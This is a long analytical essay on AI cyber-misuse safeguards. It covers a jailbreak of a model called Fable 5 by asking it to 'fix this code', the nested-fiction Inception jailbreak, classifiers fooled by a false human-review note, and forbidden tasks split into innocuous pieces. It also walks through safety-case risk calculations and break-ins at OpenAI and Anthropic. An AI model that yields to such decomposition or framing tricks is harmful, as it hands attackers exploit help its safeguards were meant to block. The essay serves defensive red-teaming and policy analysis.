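Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report (Fortune, 2026). She created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and appears to be the only outside expert who read the report during the dispute.

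Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes how the researchers tested the model on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. Through several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Such a script often has to trigger the flaw to check that the repair works, so it can also show an attacker how to exploit unrepaired copies. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model itself produced code that demonstrated an exploit.

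Moussouris argues that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Defenders constantly need to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she says that removing the model's ability to help with this would make it worse at defence. She also points out that export controls do not reach foreign and open-weight models, many of which she expects to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. She had seen a similar problem in 2013, when an international agreement on export controls added "intrusion software" in language so broad that it also covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. She later helped negotiate exemptions for them.

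Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the order. Moussouris acknowledges that they had not read Amazon's report. Their letter is good evidence that defenders value these models, but not much evidence of how dangerous this method was.

Anthropic accepted that the method got past a safeguard, but said it worked only on requests within the classifiers' safety margin, which are probably harmless. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. Anthropic also argued that all safeguards in the industry have narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing a model over a single narrow jailbreak would stop nearly every new release.

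In response to that last argument, an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. On this view, a narrow jailbreak matters more when the model behind the safeguards is stronger. A source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic "overly confident" and complained that it had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

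### Who misjudged what

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it correctly said that the safeguards were vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and the UK Institute had already found a method for single questions. The bounties asked people to produce attacks such as ransomware or a working exploit, so they could easily have missed Amazon's method. A participant who got Fable 5 to repair some code would have had nothing to submit.

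It is harder to judge how serious the bypass was. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which are convenient for checking whether a method works, but weaker models could also find them. To learn whether the method gave attackers something new, someone would have to try it on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris reports such a test. Weaker models reproduced Amazon's results, which shows that those results were harmless, but not that the method would be harmless on every program.

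Anthropic's tests of the unprotected model give some idea of how much more an attacker could have gained.

| Task | Mythos 5 succeeds | Opus 4.8 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Crash a program without any hint about its flaws | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Turn a known Firefox crash into a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Mythos 5 is somewhat better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws and ten times as successful at exploiting them in Firefox. A method that unlocks only its ability to find flaws therefore gives an attacker the smaller part of the model's advantage, which supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor. However, the gap of more than 18 percentage points in the second row means that Mythos 5 finds a flaw in some programs where Opus 4.8 doesn't, and those may be the programs an attacker cares about most.

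The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had changed the safeguards, so the decision doesn't prove that officials thought they had been wrong. Anthropic had trained the classifier that stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

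The new classifier also partly contradicts Moussouris's claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. Anthropic blocked it, but the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as she had predicted.

Anthropic soon dropped this restriction. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1, which lets everyone look for flaws in source code. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that people with access to source code are more often defenders. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. In some outside tests, it also wrote inputs that demonstrated a flaw, which Anthropic's policy now permits. Less than three months after the order, Anthropic was openly offering much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a trick to get.

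This change of policy suggests that Anthropic still believed what it had argued in June. It doesn't show that the company was right, since Anthropic made both judgements. If attackers do more with these abilities than Anthropic expects, it will have repeated the mistake on a larger scale.

The officials seem to have made the clearer error. They treated access to part of a powerful model as a threat in itself, although an attacker could have got the same results from GPT-5.5 without a jailbreak. Anthropic's clearest error was to misjudge how the government would react, rather than to misjudge attackers. The company had told officials about the release several times, and a source close to the company says they did not object.

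The dispute is weak evidence about whether Anthropic underestimates hidden attackers, because it involved no known attacker. Professional testers, Amazon's researchers and someone who posts jailbreaks publicly found the methods. Fable 5 was available for only three days before the shutdown, so Anthropic had little time to observe anyone else. The dispute does show that a developer, an investor and a government can reach opposite conclusions about the same jailbreak because they assume different things about what attackers already have.

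### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed an agreed scale for rating jailbreaks, and began writing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

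To reach a level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | What it measures | How a developer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Test public tools and other models, then estimate what attackers have in private |
| Breadth | How many different tasks or targets the same method works on | Try it on more tasks |
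| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the method into an attack | Give the method to people of varying skill and watch them |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the method | Search public sources, then estimate who else has found it |

A developer can largely measure breadth and ease of weaponization on its own, but capability gain and discoverability also depend on attackers it may never have observed.

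If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, whatever its other properties. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the gain would have been large. If someone did the same today, the gain would be zero, because attackers can already find the flaw with any scanner.

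If Anthropic's account of its tests is accurate, the results in Amazon's report would also score zero for capability gain, so a finding that led the government to restrict two models would get the lowest possible rating. That rating may well be right, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that produces it. The rating could change if an assessor scored everything the method might unlock instead of only the examples in the report.

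Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools can make it look more serious than it is. Anthropic can test public tools, but an intelligence service may secretly have better ones, in which case it would gain less from the jailbreak than the score suggests. But for most attackers, the public tools are probably a reasonable basis for comparison.

The discoverability score can also be wrong in the opposite direction. A method gets the full score if it is already public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. But the reporter can promise only their own silence, and someone else may have found the same method without telling anyone.

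A confidential report can be a reason to think that others have the method. Suppose 20 groups are independently looking for jailbreaks, and a method is equally likely to be easy to find, giving each group a 20% chance of finding it, or hard, giving each a 1% chance. The chance that at least one of any 19 groups has found it is about 58%. If the twentieth group reports the method in confidence, the method is probably easy to find, and the chance that at least one of the other 19 has it rises to about 95%. Under the draft scale, the same report would lower the discoverability score to zero.

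These numbers are invented, and real groups may overlap much less. In RAND's study of secret software flaws, outsiders disclosed only a small share of one group's collection each year. But those flaws took skill to find, while programmers ask AI models to "fix this code" all the time. Before the news came out, Amazon's method fit both extremes of the axis, since a trusted reporter was keeping it confidential and almost anyone could have stumbled on it. The draft gives no rule for choosing between the two.

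Some evidence also suggests that outsiders have methods that work. The bounty programme 0DIN already had 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when Amazon's method made the news, and it expects its researchers to find dozens more.

Anthropic has good reasons to give some weight to secrecy. A public jailbreak can reach thousands of people in a day, while a secret one helps only those who have found it. Assessors may also raise the total score but not lower it. Anthropic lists several reasons to raise it, such as when the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix. The list, which Anthropic says is incomplete, does not include the possibility that others already know the method. A simple change would be to give a confidential method zero only if it was also hard to find.

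### After the return

In September, Anthropic still used the same four axes and wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5. In June it had said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The September claim is weaker because Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak known only to a few experts would not fit that description.

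Other tests give some support to the stronger claim. FAR.AI reported no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and Trajectory Labs found none for Fable 5.1 in roughly 74 hours, though it reported 11 possible narrow ones. Anthropic judged that one of these was permitted repair work. In the other ten, the testers split a forbidden task into pieces that looked defensive or educational, and never told Fable 5.1 what the pieces were for. Four of these attempts produced a working exploit, but only after a weaker AI model supplied the critical steps.

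Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, but does not report testing this. If so, the attackers gained nothing from using it. Otherwise, Fable 5.1 contributed to an exploit without giving any single answer that its safeguards were supposed to block. To find out, Anthropic again has to know what attackers could do with other models, this time with several models together.

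In June, Anthropic said that it would monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it opened a programme for people who find ways past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. A complaint from December suggests that the company doesn't always answer reports about its models. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a security researcher told the company about two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and the company marked them as resolved. The researcher later found that one of them still worked with exactly the same prompts, and says that Anthropic did not reply to emails about it.

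In this jailbreak, called Inception, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second scenario inside the first, and continues there until the model gives forbidden answers. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, has published a description of it and lists seven other affected AI products, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The complaint is about Claude in general, not Fable 5, and rests on one researcher's account. If that account is accurate, Anthropic did not need to guess what attackers knew, because the method was public and the company already had the prompts to test it.

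## How do safety cases and company frameworks allow for attackers nobody has seen?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before knowing who will attack it. In the safety case that Clymer and colleagues sketched in May 2025, a hypothetical developer bases that decision on a calculation. The developer wants to show that an AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a chosen threshold.

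### From a red team's hours to a risk estimate

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests, which should cover each stage of an attacker's project in roughly the proportions a real attacker would use. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests, because they might otherwise build safeguards that block only those. If a request is too dangerous to show to the red team, the developer can substitute a milder one, but must demonstrate that the safeguards treat both equally strictly.

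The red team then tries to get answers. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). This gives a curve for each tester, relating hours spent to the number of requests answered. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

The developer tests account bans separately. A team that kept losing its accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, without actually banning them, and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

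An uplift model then converts hours into harm. The expected harm in a year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year and D is the expected damage if one succeeds. The time an attacker spends is t, f(t) is the probability density of that time, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral averages the chance of success over attackers who give up early and attackers who give up late. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.

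The developer calculates R twice, once for a world without the assistant, using the success curve p_none, and once for the assistant with its safeguards, using p_post. The uplift is the second figure minus the first. The paper's formula for the world without the assistant uses p_pre, the curve for an assistant with no safeguards, but this is a misprint, because the paper's definitions call for p_none. Taken literally, the printed formula would mean that an assistant with safeguards could never add risk.

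The developer works out p_post from p_pre and the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

In this equation, r is the number of requests answered so far, Q is the number of requests a novice would make per week to an unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. An attacker gets r answers in r/Q weeks without safeguards. Safeguards add E(r) to that time, but the attacker's chance of success with r answers is the same. For example, if 20 answers take two weeks without safeguards and evading the safeguards takes another four, an attacker has the same chance of success after six weeks with safeguards as after two weeks without them.

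The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. The red team keeps working after release, and if the risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

### A worked example

Suppose ten people a year make an attempt and none of them could succeed without AI. With an unprotected assistant, each week of work adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, so p_pre(t) = 0.002t. Nine of the ten give up after 4 weeks, and the tenth after 30. The average attempt lasts 6.6 weeks and has a 1.32% chance of success, so the expected harm from ten attempts is 0.132D, where D is the expected harm from one success. If safeguards triple the time needed, the expected harm from ten attempts falls to 0.044D.

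Now suppose that the persistent tenth can get past the safeguards without losing any time, perhaps because they have a private jailbreak. The expected harm becomes

10 × 0.002 × (0.9 × 4/3 + 0.1 × 30) × D = 0.084D,

which is nearly double the developer's estimate. If the threshold were 0.06D, the developer would release a model that it should have held back.

| Who gets past the safeguards without losing time | Expected harm in a year |
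|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.044D |
| A random tenth of attackers | 0.053D |
| The most persistent tenth | 0.084D |
| Everybody | 0.132D |

The two middle rows involve the same number of skilled attackers, but a jailbreak is worth much more to someone who keeps working for 30 weeks. In the safety case, experts estimate how long attackers persist and a red team measures how quickly people get past the safeguards, but the calculation doesn't connect the two. People who are good at jailbreaking may persist longer because they make progress. If so, the developer's estimate will be too low even if its averages for persistence and skill are correct.

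The table also shows that if the safeguards stopped nobody, the harm would be three times the estimate. That is the largest error that misjudging the safeguards can cause, whereas underestimating the number of attempts can cause an error of any size.

Safeguards may also delay an attacker by a fixed amount of time instead of slowing every request. Suppose an attacker needs two and two-thirds weeks to find a universal jailbreak, after which the safeguards stop nothing. A four-week attacker then has one and a third weeks of useful work, the same as when the safeguards tripled the time needed. But a 30-week attacker has more than 27 useful weeks instead of 10, and the expected harm is 0.079D instead of 0.044D. The red team's curves would show the difference only if the testers kept going long enough to find the jailbreak.

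Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 gives an idea of how much one-off work a jailbreak could take. Anthropic later reported that the four people who got answers to all eight questions each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. For someone working full-time, 50 hours is about a third of a four-week attempt but only 4% of a 30-week one. Some of the work wasn't one-off, since the final question still took at least three hours after the other seven.

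### Where unseen skill enters the calculation

The safety case covers only novices with less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues exclude everyone else on the single claim that the assistant can push risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route. They support this claim with experts' assessment of tests of the model's abilities.

That claim is plausible for an assistant that mostly explains things a trained biologist already knows. It is harder to defend for hacking, because a model can save professionals a lot of work. Suppose the persistent tenth in the example are experts whom safeguards don't slow down, and their chance of success rises by 1.5 percentage points a week without AI and 2 points with it. Most of the harm they do would have happened without AI, but the extra half point a week over 30 weeks adds 0.15D to the expected harm, more than three times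 the developer's whole estimate.

Even among novices, the success curve p(t) is the same for everyone, so attackers with the same amount of useful time have the same chance of success. The evasion time E(r) can vary between people, but the developer learns about that variation from its testers, so the fastest attacker in the model is about as fast as the fastest tester. The safety case claims that testers are "more competent on average" than novices, but that doesn't rule out a small group of unusually good attackers. In the example, such a group made up one in ten attackers and nearly doubled the harm.

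Another assumption in the model is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant. But someone who finds that the safeguards firmly block one question may look for another way to do that step, which the experts who wrote the requests might not have thought of. The red team's hours on the original question would then be too high an estimate of the time the attacker needs.

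The developer also has to guess how easily attackers can get around account bans. Testers can't break the law to get new accounts, so experts adjust the test result to allow for illegal methods, such as using somebody else's identity. This adjustment could be large, since the operator of the chikungunya platform was back on Claude within days of a ban.

The safety case also counts the developer's quick fixes for jailbreaks as a defence. Every 24 hours, the developer retrains its models on jailbreaks that its classifiers catch, that somebody posts online or that a bounty hunter reports. During the red-team test, it also retrains them after every three successful requests, since experts think a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. But if the developer fixes every jailbreak that its testers use successfully, the test will include a defence that real attackers face only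 when someone notices them.

Clymer and colleagues make two further assumptions about people who might tamper with the system. The first is that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. The second is that nobody who might poison a model's training data would plausibly want to help novices make pathogens. These are reasonable guesses about motives, but the developer has no test for either. If the first is wrong, someone may remove the safeguards, and the red team's measurements would no longer apply.

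Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can make all of them cautious.

### Advantages for the testers

The red team gets several advantages to make up for the attackers' unknown skill. Testers can begin with the easiest requests, while someone building a weapon has to ask about each step when they reach it. Testers also learn at once whether an answer is good enough. For an even more cautious test, the developer could give them the correct answers in advance, so they could see where the model was going wrong.

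Testers know at least as much about the safeguards as attackers do. Contractors shouldn't own shares in the company. The developer drops any who do much worse than the others, so the remaining team is more likely to be better than the average novice.

These advantages reduce the hours that testers need. If they make testers twice as fast, for example, the test also covers attackers who are twice as skilled as the testers. But the advantages help less when the attacker knows a method that no tester would think of, since the testers might not find it however long they worked.

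The developer therefore also buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them. This fits the safety case, but a jailbreak that costs $100,000 would stay on the market for richer buyers. Anthropic's 2025 bounty paid at most $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, so a novice with just under $30,000 could have outbid it. Anthropic planned to reconsider its payments if it found evidence that jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere.

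### If the safeguards suddenly fail

Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. In the simulation, attackers start at random times during the year. When the jailbreak appears, people who are halfway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unprotected assistant. With the example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month does so before that happens.

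The simulation assumes that somebody eventually defeats the safeguards completely, so the skill of the best jailbreaker matters less than how quickly the developer finds out. If the risk crosses the threshold after three months and a response takes one month, the developer has two months to notice the jailbreak. It would probably notice a public jailbreak within days, but a secret one might take longer. Mandiant's median time for noticing spies in a network was 122 days, about twice as long as the developer has. Noticing a jailbreak in a company's own traffic is a different task, but there is no good reason to assume it always takes less than two months.

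A secret jailbreak does less damage than the simulation assumes because fewer people have it. In the worked example, the harm is 0.132D if everyone has the jailbreak and 0.084D if only the most persistent tenth do. However, the simulation may understate how long people can use a secret jailbreak.

A public jailbreak could do more damage than the simulation estimates. Clymer and colleagues assume that its release doesn't change the number of attempts. If the news doubled that number, the expected harm in the example would rise to 0.264D, twice what it would be with no safeguards and the usual number of attempts.

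The researchers acknowledge that the one-month deadline is arbitrary. It would be too slow if a single jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, and the researchers leave such threats as an open problem. Hacking with AI agents may often be such a threat, since the cloud attack that Google described in September took less than six hours.

### When caution adds up

If a developer responds to this uncertainty by choosing a high value for everything it doesn't know, the effects of those choices multiply. Doubling its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success raises the expected harm in the example from 0.044D to 0.352D, more than twice the best estimate for the same model with no safeguards. The developer would then have to withhold a model whose risk may be well below the threshold, which is the "crying wolf" problem that Clymer and colleagues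 want to avoid.

Developers would do better to add caution where they are most uncertain. In the example, replacing the single evasion time with a small group of persistent attackers who evade the safeguards freely raises the estimate from 0.044D to 0.084D. This increase is much smaller than the one from doubling three numbers, and a reviewer can see exactly which attackers it accounts for. The developer still has to guess the group's size.

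*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, UK AISI's own summary of the safety case, says that some developers will probably need stricter thresholds or different threat models. A company whose model is mainly useful to hackers couldn't simply copy the safety case's assumption that only novices matter.

### The attackers Anthropic set aside in 2025

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it activated new protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the time, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what protections its models need as they become more capable, required safeguards that were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic thought nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the expected harm, so it didn't try to calculate it. Instead it identified the most likely ways somebody could misuse the model and put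 significant obstacles in front of them.

The company rejected a stricter reading of its policy that would have required it to guard against every possible route. It argued that extraordinarily restrictive measures against unlikely threats could have drawbacks that outweighed their benefits and could take effort away from other safety work. It treated a publicly known universal jailbreak as the main threat and considered six other ways attackers could get sustained help.

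| Other route | Why Anthropic thought it unlikely in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| The attacker finds a private universal jailbreak | They would have to find it well before bounty hunters, red teams and people who post jailbreaks |
| The attacker buys a private jailbreak | It would also have to stay secret among a few buyers, and buying it risks detection |
| The attacker abuses a trusted customer's exemption | Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and watches for leaked API keys |
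| The attacker steals the model's weights | Its security makes theft very challenging for the vast majority of attackers |
| Somebody else steals the weights and shares the model widely | Theft is difficult, and Anthropic would probably notice and act to shut the model down |
| The attacker asks harmless-looking questions | Anthropic designed its classifiers to block this |

The argument about private jailbreaks compares one attacker's search with everyone else's, and it works well if the others are likely to find the same jailbreak soon. But RAND's study of secret software flaws suggests that many people can take a long time to find a flaw that one skilled group already knows.

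Jailbreaks may not last as long, because fixing one can also stop others. To test this, Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-team exercise into an older and a newer half. It had AI models write variations on the older attacks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is good evidence that a classifier can learn to stop later attacks, but both halves came from the same exercise, and an attack from someone outside it might have less in common with the training examples.

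For bought jailbreaks, Anthropic relies on several unlikely conditions all having to be met. If a purchase requires four independent conditions, each with a 30% chance of being met, all four would be met less than 1% of the time. But the conditions may not be independent. A professional seller who is good at keeping a jailbreak secret would probably also choose discreet buyers and help them avoid detection. If such sellers are rare, the average chance of meeting every condition is still low, but a weapons-maker who found one of these sellers could meet several conditions at once.

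Anthropic's reason for dismissing harmless-looking questions is weaker, because it describes what the classifiers were designed to do rather than how well they did it. When Anthropic tested them on existing question sets, the system blocked everything from an internal trial about planning an attack, 72.3% of a set of virology problems and 64.6% of a broader set about dangerous knowledge. The last two sets leave out the most hazardous material, so their scores don't measure how many dangerous requests the classifiers would miss. The scores also don't show whether someone could combine permitted answers into something harmful.

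Anthropic also predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It considered periods when its classifiers were down to be similar but worse, and expected them to be rare. The eleven-month gap on its contractors' platforms began in the same month. The prediction was about public failures, but during the gap the contractors had the equivalent of a universal jailbreak every day.

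Anthropic had planned to check that its safeguards worked consistently across its products, but the contractors appeared in none of its seven threats.

### People who need less help

The 2025 threat model also gave less protection against people who need only a little help from AI. Anthropic focused on people with a basic scientific education and expected them to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It admitted some uncertainty about this, since someone might get a good plan in a short conversation and then spend months carrying it out without AI.

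This exclusion affects more capable people most, because they are the most likely to need only a short conversation. The classifiers mostly let through the two toxin researchers in state-supported programmes, for example. Anthropic had decided that such people weren't the attackers its classifiers should stop, and hadn't underestimated what they could do.

A sensible argument for this choice is that a state laboratory already has experts, equipment and money, and blocking everything it might find useful would also block a great deal of ordinary biology. Anthropic also measured harm relative to what attackers could do with 2023 tools, and by that standard a state programme gains less from AI than a novice does. But a smaller gain for a group with a good chance of success can still add a lot of expected harm, as the example with the experts showed.

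The phrase "the vast majority of attackers" creates a similar problem for theft. Suppose 100 groups want to steal a model's weights, and 95 of them have no chance. If each of the other five has an independent 10% chance of succeeding in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%, even though the security stops the vast majority of attackers. RAND's two highest categories contain few groups, so a count of attackers barely reflects the ones who matter most.

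For the weapons threat, Anthropic could reply that a government that stole the weights would have little reason to share them with a novice. That makes state theft less relevant to novice misuse, but it doesn't address what the government itself might do with the model.

### The break-in at OpenAI

In 2026 two small security companies got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. The break-ins show that attackers can do this without a state's resources, though neither company is known to have reached a model's weights.

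On 25 July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains that they combined a flaw in the outside software behind OpenAI's help forum with a mistake in OpenAI's own login system. One employee's account was connected to the company's internal code. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers had the employee's AI coding tool propose a harmless change to that code, then stopped.

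The team completed the attack less than 72 hours after discovering the first flaw, but it had begun studying leading AI companies a few months earlier and already understood OpenAI's systems well. On RAND's scale, three skilled people working for a few months fall between a lone professional and a criminal syndicate. An attacker starting from nothing would probably have needed much longer than three days, but far fewer people than a state's thousand.

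AI made a large difference during those three days. The researchers found the flaw in the forum's software with Claude Opus 4.8 but couldn't get that model to build a reliable attack. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that they had a working attack overnight after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. A careful estimate of what three people could do would have been out of date within days, even though OpenAI's systems hadn't changed.

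Сизов (2026) reports in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* that Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, said anyone could use such tools for $200 a month to hack a company like OpenAI. "Anyone" is probably too pessimistic, because the three researchers knew where to look and how to combine the two flaws. But Fredrikson's comment does show why a threat model based on an attacker's budget can go wrong, since the same $10,000 buys a much stronger attack when AI does more of the work.

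The attack also didn't need a secret stock of software flaws. The developers of the faulty image-processing library had changed the code the year before, but the fix hadn't reached the version the forum used. A threat model in which only governments exploit little-known flaws would therefore have missed this attack.

OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report and later paid the team $6,500. It said that the payment was only for the flaw on its own side and that its bug bounty had explicitly excluded the forum. A company may have good reasons not to invite attacks on a supplier's servers, but attackers don't have to respect that limit. The bounty's record was therefore least informative about the route that worked.

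### The break-in at Anthropic

The second company, Cathedral, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems. The agents took less than 12 hours and exploited flaws in third-party administration and sales software, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays reporting by The Washington Post. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited amount of information from its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It also said that its source code, model weights and user conversations were safe, and that Cathedral had exaggerated what the break-in meant for national security.

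Anthropic's monitoring worked at least partly, which is better evidence than a promise that it would work. However, 12 hours is a short time, and these attackers intended to report what they found. Spies would have had more reason to move slowly and avoid attention. If the monitoring detected only part of Cathedral's activity, a more careful intruder might have stayed longer.

### What the break-ins say about theft

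Neither break-in disproves Anthropic's 2025 claim that most attackers would find it very hard to steal its weights. A company can protect its weights much more strictly than its business systems and internal code. Even if the weights had been perfectly protected, an intruder could still have read salaries and sales records.

But the break-ins don't confirm the claim either. Hacktron stopped as soon as it had proved its access to OpenAI's code, so nobody learned how much further the team could have gone. Anthropic's statement that its weights were safe similarly describes what Cathedral took, without establishing what a larger group could have reached from the same starting point given several months.

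Salary records and internal messages could also help an intruder with a later theft by showing who manages the sensitive systems, which of those people might accept a bribe, and how they write to each other. RAND's experts counted recruiting or deceiving insiders among the ways to steal weights. A developer that considers its business systems separately from the weights may therefore underestimate an attacker who uses those systems to reach the weights.

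The OpenAI case bears more directly on the assumption in Clymer and colleagues' safety case that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Somebody who can alter a company's code may be able to weaken a safeguard without stealing anything. Hacktron only proposed a change, which the company would still have had to accept and use. Still, three outsiders got close enough that a developer couldn't rely on attackers' lack of ability and would need evidence about its code reviews.

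It is also unclear how typical these two successes are. Security companies publicise the break-ins that work, and other teams may have tried the same companies and failed. Both attackers entered through software from other suppliers, a weakness that most large organisations share. Crónica Viva reports that Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, called connections between outside applications and corporate systems an enormous problem for everyone.

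OpenAI has since brought both groups into its own testing. It announced a security project with Cathedral on 2 November and another with Hacktron four days later (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services*, 2026). Hacktron will test the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, including the kind it used to get in.

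## What can a developer do about attackers it cannot observe?

OpenAI brought in Hacktron and Cathedral, testers who had already broken into a leading AI company. Most attackers never identify themselves to developers. A developer can use harder tests, rewards and shared data to try to learn what those attackers could do. It can also choose defences that still help if it has misjudged them.

### Giving testers a head start

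Testers who are weaker than the attackers can make up some of the difference with help that attackers don't get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave government testers models with no safeguards, the design of the classifiers, a list of known weaknesses and the detailed rules about what to block. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores. An ordinary attacker learns only whether a request got through, but someone who sees the score can tell whether a change of wording helped.

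The testers found serious weaknesses. For example, text could get past the early classifiers if it included a false note saying that a human had already reviewed it. The universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign the classifiers disguised harmful exchanges. Anthropic doesn't say how much longer the testers would have needed without the extra help, so it is unclear how strong an attacker these tests covered.

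A developer can roughly estimate how much extra help its testers need. Suppose each tester works for 40 hours, and the developer is worried about an attacker who is twice as fast as a tester and works full-time for six months, or about 1,000 hours. A tester would need 2,000 hours to do the same work, so the extra help has to make testers 50 times as fast. Hiring more testers doesn't lower that number unless they build on each other's work.

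The advantages developers usually give testers may be worth much less. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the defence MELON, full knowledge of its design raised their success rate from 76% to 95%. If every extra hour of work had the same chance of success, they could have achieved about the same without that knowledge by doing twice the work. Exempting testors from account bans saves them only the time attackers spend getting new accounts, which may be a few days. More time is the most dependable advantage. A tester who works for 1,000 hours has to be only twice as fast as usual to match the attacker in the example, but a developer would have to delay a release for months to allow that much testing.

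A developer could measure how much the help speeds up its testers by splitting them at random into a group with help and a group without, then having both attack an old version of the safeguards with known weaknesses. If the group without help needs 60 hours and the group with help needs 12, the help makes testers five times as fast. The comparison has to include testers who never succeed, or it will leave out the slowest. It also can't show whether the help would lead testers to a kind of attack that neither group has thought of.

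### Testers who did not build the safeguards

Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. In the United States, outside testing is now normal for the largest developers. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

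Outside testers can still share the developer's assumptions. Anthropic gave the government teams its list of forbidden requests, which helped them choose targets but may have made them less likely to ask what was missing. One outside firm's mistakes could also affect tests across much of the industry. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that incidents at three companies involved the same firm.

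Suppose each of two teams misses 20% of a system's weaknesses. If their misses are unrelated, both teams miss only 4% of the weaknesses. But if neither team would ever think of a certain 10% of the weaknesses, and their other misses are unrelated, both miss about 11%. Adding a third team of the same kind lowers this only to about 10%. Capture-recapture wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of the teams would list the weaknesses they all fail to think of.

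A developer therefore gains more from a different kind of tester than from another team of jailbreakers. An identity fraud investigator, for instance, might have thought of applying for a job with one of Anthropic's vendors.

### What an unclaimed reward shows

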